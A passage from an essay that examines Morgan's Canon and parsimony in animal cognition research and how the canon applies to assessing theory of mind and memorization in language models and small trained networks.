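| Behavior-reading evolved before the split, and humans added mind-reading after it | 1 | 2 |

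Of the first two accounts, the one in which chimpanzees only read behavior is simpler if we count processes, but the one in which they read minds is simpler if we count changes. The third account, Povinelli and Vonk's reinterpretation hypothesis, requires no more changes than the first and gives chimpanzees fewer processes. De Waal's argument therefore works only against skeptics who think the similar behavior of the two species has separate origins, which Povinelli and Vonk do not.

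Calling a process simpler can also mean that it ranks lower. Researchers usually give the lowest rank to associative learning, in which an animal learns from experience to link events. They often justify this by pointing to how widespread it is, since nearly all vertebrates learn by association, as do honeybees and cuttlefish. Adrian Currie similarly reads the canon as a preference for traits that are ancient or evolve easily, because more species are likely to have them.

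According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, Mikhalevich thinks it may be circular to favor associative explanations because association is widespread. If researchers credit association whenever it fits the data, it will look more widespread than it is. Fitzpatrick writes in *Against Morgan's Canon* that association may not be simple either. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has long argued that even standard conditioning experiments require models in which animals process much richer information. An associative explanation may also need more assumptions about an animal's past than an explanation that appeals to higher processes.

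### Following the evidence alone

Fitzpatrick distinguishes four versions of the canon in current use. The *prohibitive* canon bans mental explanations of animal behavior, as many behaviorists did. Under the *conservative* canon, researchers accept the lowest explanation that fits the data. Under the *restraining* canon, they merely refrain from accepting a higher explanation while a lower one is available. The *cautionary* canon only reminds students that earlier researchers often overestimated animals' mental abilities.

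Fitzpatrick rejects all four. He objects that the conservative canon turns a lack of evidence into a conclusion. Carruthers, for example, used it to infer that animals probably cannot think about their own thoughts, on the grounds that simpler processes could explain the experiments. Someone worried about crediting animals with too much could have suspended judgment instead. The conservative canon might also discourage good research. Karl von Frisch spent decades establishing that honeybees dance to tell one another where food is. Throughout that time, a lower explanation was available, that bees just follow the scent on returning foragers.

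The restraining canon avoids this mistake, but it requires extra care only with higher explanations. Fitzpatrick replaces it with a principle he calls Evidentialism, under which researchers should not endorse any explanation, high or low, unless the evidence favors it over the alternatives. The evidence can include facts about a species' brain, way of life and relatives. For example, a fruit fly's brain is so small that it is reasonable to doubt the fly thinks about its own thoughts, but this reason does not apply to chimpanzees.

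Karin-D'Arcy defends the canon as a way of making researchers "dig deeper". A driver who moves off when the light turns green may understand that the cross traffic has stopped, may be following a learned routine, or may have learned that other drivers honk if she stays put. An observer can't tell which just by watching her. Karin-D'Arcy would attribute the most general of these processes until further tests rule it out. The choice of default matters more with apes, because experiments on them are small and seldom repeated. If researchers assume by default that apes are similar to humans, that assumption may survive only because nobody has tested it properly.

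The example also counts against the default, because most drivers do know why they go on green, and an observer who settled for the honking explanation would usually be wrong. Karin-D'Arcy can answer that drivers can tell us what they know, and that Morgan's 1903 addition allows for such independent evidence. But then the evidence decides between the explanations, as Fitzpatrick recommends. He also points out that twentieth-century psychologists accepted conditioning as the explanation of nearly all animal behavior without enough evidence, so they needed to investigate further too.

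Scientists might still have a practical reason to favor one side if one kind of mistake does more harm. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that scientists advising on animal welfare should consider the consequences of being wrong. Wrongly denying that an animal can suffer may be worse than wrongly affirming it. This reasoning supports caution about lower explanations as often as about higher ones, so it doesn't justify a general rule like Morgan's.

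*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* defends bias in another way, arguing that the field benefits when researchers with opposite biases compete, so individuals may follow whichever principle suits their hunches. On this view, some researchers have good reason to use the canon, provided that others do not. The argument is plausible for choosing what to investigate but less so for deciding what the results show, because readers need an answer about chimpanzees that does not depend on whose paper they read.

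### Comparing animals with an idealized human

Buckner thinks that skeptics about animal minds often have too flattering a view of people. He calls this "anthropofabulation", which means treating humans as the standard and exaggerating how clever they are. When a chimpanzee succeeds only by using a few visible cues, or fails when the task changes slightly, a skeptic may conclude that it lacks the human ability, even though people also rely on cues and make such mistakes. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth, who is cautious about attributing sophisticated abilities to animals, writes that research keeps finding simple and unconscious processes behind human behavior.

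Buckner's charge applies to arguments from failure. It does not affect the logical problem, which arises even for an animal that makes no mistakes. The charge is also a good reason to test people on the same task as a language model. Trott and colleagues did this, but Muchovej and colleagues did not.

### What researchers make of the canon

Philosophers' objections do not seem to have persuaded most people who study animals. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, expected some comparative psychologists to be surprised to learn that philosophers considered the canon illegitimate. Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021), in *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, asked researchers whether the canon is important for interpreting results, and over 70 percent of the 210 who responded agreed. Many qualified their answers in comments. Only about a fifth of those who received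 the survey completed it, so the true figure could be rather different.

In 2025 Konstantinos Voudouris, Benjamin Farrar, Lucy Cheke and Halina published a survey of over 200 comparative psychologists on their views of the canon. Halina reports that these views differed in some ways from how the published literature describes them. In particular, the psychologists did not seem to see the canon as dividing associative from cognitive explanations. A commentary on the survey, *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), concludes that researchers still value the canon but apply it more flexibly than they used to.

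This fits Fitzpatrick's suspicion that many who state the conservative canon follow a weaker rule in practice. If so, some of the philosophers' criticism applies to a rule that few working scientists use. The 70 percent is also harder to interpret, since two researchers can both call the canon important but disagree about what it requires. The distinction between associative and cognitive processes may itself be partly an artifact of method. Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, argues that it comes from the way psychologists generate hypotheses.

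### Applying the canon to language models

Suppose a language model answers a new set of false-belief questions correctly. It may have a general model of minds, or the text-regularity explanation may be right. Each version of the canon leads to a different response:

| Version | Response to the model's success | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitive | Never credit it with representing mental states | Ignores evidence from inside the model |
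| Conservative | Conclude that it uses text regularities | Accepts a regularity that nobody may have found in the model |
| Restraining | Do not yet credit it with a model of minds | Makes no such demand of the text-regularity explanation |
| Cautionary | Remember Clever Hans | Gives no guidance on weighing the results |
| Evidentialism | Ask which explanation the evidence favors | Does not say which alternatives to test first |

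The prohibitive canon is the hardest version to defend for language models. Its supporters argued that science cannot study an animal's mental processes because nobody can observe them. But researchers can observe what happens inside an open language model, and they have changed its answers by altering the parts that track who saw what. It is still unclear whether those parts represent beliefs, and it would be pointless to ban researchers from asking.

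Evolutionary parsimony does not apply to language models, because they and humans have no common ancestor from which both could have inherited a way of understanding minds. This weakens De Waal's inference from similar behavior to similar processes. Unlike chimpanzees, language models are also trained to imitate us by predicting text that people wrote, so their answers would resemble ours even if they produced them in a completely different way.

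That leaves the number of processes and their rank. To rank processes in a language model, we need to know which count as lower, but Morgan's scale was made for animals. Memorization is the obvious candidate for the lowest. Language models certainly memorize, since they can recite famous passages word for word.

Memorization is the lower process, but it can take up far more of a model than working out what characters believe. Suppose a set of stories about moved objects uses 20 characters, 20 objects and 20 pairs of containers, which gives 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 stories. A model that memorized the answers would have to store all 8,000, while one that worked out what each character believed could use the same method every time. A compact general model should also predict unfamiliar text better, since a memorized answer doesn't help with a story the model has never seen.

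However, a skeptic can propose the rule "name the place where the object was when the character left" instead of memorization. This rule also covers all 8,000 stories and is at least as compact as a model of beliefs. It fails when someone phones the character to say the object has moved, or when the containers are transparent. Covering each exception would make the rule longer. Compactness therefore favors a general model of minds only if the training text contains many such exceptions and the language model handles them.

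### Morgan's premises in a trained network

Researchers can check Morgan's two premises more directly in a network than in an animal, because they can examine the network throughout its training. The best evidence comes from small networks that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. There are 144 such sums. A network that had memorized half of them would get those 72 right and about 6 of the others by guessing, while one that had learned the general method would get all 144 right.

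Millière and Rathkopf describe a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues followed through this kind of training in 2022. The network later lost the memorized answers that had interfered with its general method. It then had the higher ability without the lower one, contrary to Morgan's first premise. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that other fully trained networks can contain both a general method and a more limited one, so the premise is true of some networks.

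Morgan could make the weaker claim that the lower ability always has to develop first. Nanda's network is compatible with this, but one example cannot show that memorizing was a necessary step. Even if the weaker claim were true, it would not support the canon, which is about the abilities a system has now.

The second premise has to be restated for networks, since they don't evolve. Training repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors, so the corresponding claim is that a new ability develops only if it improves the network's score. Once a network has memorized every training example, a general method can't get any more of them right. But training often also penalizes large internal weights, and a general method may improve the score by using smaller ones. The premise can therefore be true if we count smaller weights as an advantage.

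If we do count it, Morgan's argument is no longer convincing. It depends on the inference that if a lower faculty is enough for everything an animal does, the animal lacks the higher one. Memorization was enough for everything these networks were trained on, but they developed a general method anyway. Brains take a lot of energy to grow and run, so Morgan's argument about animals may have the same gap.

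These networks were tiny and learned only one kind of sum. A large language model is trained on so much varied text that memorizing will never be enough, which gives general methods an even greater advantage. But those methods need not include a model of minds. In most sentences about people, what a character believes is also true, so a language model can usually predict the next word from the facts alone. Representing beliefs separately helps only where beliefs and facts differ, and how much it helps there depends on how well simpler patterns predict the text.

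Researchers have found things inside language models that are also hard to place on Morgan's scale. The order labels that Prakash and colleagues found and the switch that Steele and colleagues found are not memorized stories, but they are not clearly representations of belief either. A researcher who had to choose between a "higher" and a "lower" explanation before looking inside the models would probably have missed both.

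### Mistakes in both directions

Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers are careful not to overestimate language models but careless about underestimating them. When a model does well, critics ask whether it has the ability or has found a shortcut, but when it does badly, they often conclude at once that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this second habit auxiliary oversight, because it overlooks other factors that can make a capable system fail.

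Models sometimes fail a test because of how it asks the question. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models knew that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". The models often did worse when asked to choose the better sentence than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. Judging sentences on request is an extra skill, which a model can lack even if it is sensitive to grammar.

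Unequal preparation can have the same effect. People outperformed language models in an experiment with complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Researchers have to be careful with this remedy, since too much practice can teach a subject the answers, as it may have done with the begging chimpanzees.

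A model may also need more computation than the test allows. One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who was making lamps from glow sticks and jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. It favored "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. A similar limit may partly explain the low perception scores in Tong and colleagues' test, which did not let models write out their reasoning.

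Researchers could excuse any failure by blaming extra demands in the task. Millière and Rathkopf accept such an excuse only if the extra demand lowers the score and is separate from the ability being tested. Researchers can check the first condition by removing the demand and testing again. The second is harder to meet for theory of mind, because a hint about what Sam can see may also give the model part of what it should infer about Sam's mind.

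*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) draws the same lesson from animals. Early tests suggested that dogs could not keep track of a hidden object when someone moved it inside a container. Later work showed that the container distracted them, and several other tests now suggest that dogs have this ability. Similarly, language models have struggled to add large numbers partly because they process text in chunks, and a chunk may contain several digits. When researchers reduced this problem, the models did much better at arithmetic.

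Voudouris and colleagues also give an example of being too generous. Programs that recognize objects in photographs can be as accurate as people, yet changes too small for a person to notice can make them fail completely. The programs had relied on textures and other superficial patterns, and their high scores did not reveal this difference from people. Similarly, results on the standard Sally-Anne story did not reveal the weakness that versions with transparent containers later exposed.

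The words researchers use can bias them toward one mistake or the other before they have any results. In 2019, Shevlin and Halina urged researchers to be careful when applying rich psychological terms to AI. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, explain that even an ordinary verb can mislead, since "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" has the grammar of a sentence about a speaker who means something. They recommend judging each capacity separately, because evidence that a system can plan, for example, is not evidence that it feels anything.

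"Belief" has at least two meanings. Curry distinguishes an overall pattern of acting, thinking and feeling as if something were true from an internal state that causes behavior. A language model could contain a state that works like a belief about Sally without having the overall pattern we expect of a person who understands her. Researchers who claim or deny that a model "represents beliefs" should specify which meaning they intend.

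### What is left of the canon

The modest version of the canon that Halina describes transfers best to language models. If researchers already know that a species can learn by association, they should test that explanation before inferring something more sophisticated. Association comes first because there is independent evidence that the species learns this way, so the rule doesn't require a general scale of higher and lower faculties. With this rule, researchers can choose which alternatives to test first, which Evidentialism gives them no way to do.

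For language models, this means checking for memorization first, by searching the training text for the test story and trying new stories with the same logic. The explanation that a model relies on regularities in text doesn't get the same priority in general, because it covers countless possible patterns, most of which have no independent evidence. A particular pattern gets priority when someone finds it in the model or uses it to predict a new mistake.

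Morgan's 1903 addition also applies to language models, and it may be more useful for them than it was for animals. He allowed researchers to explain behavior by a higher process whenever they had independent evidence of that process. With chimpanzees, that evidence usually has to come from more behavior, which raises the logical problem again. With an open language model, researchers can look for it in the model's internal states. If they found a state that functioned like a belief, they could use it to explain a correct answer even if a text regularity would have produced the same answer.
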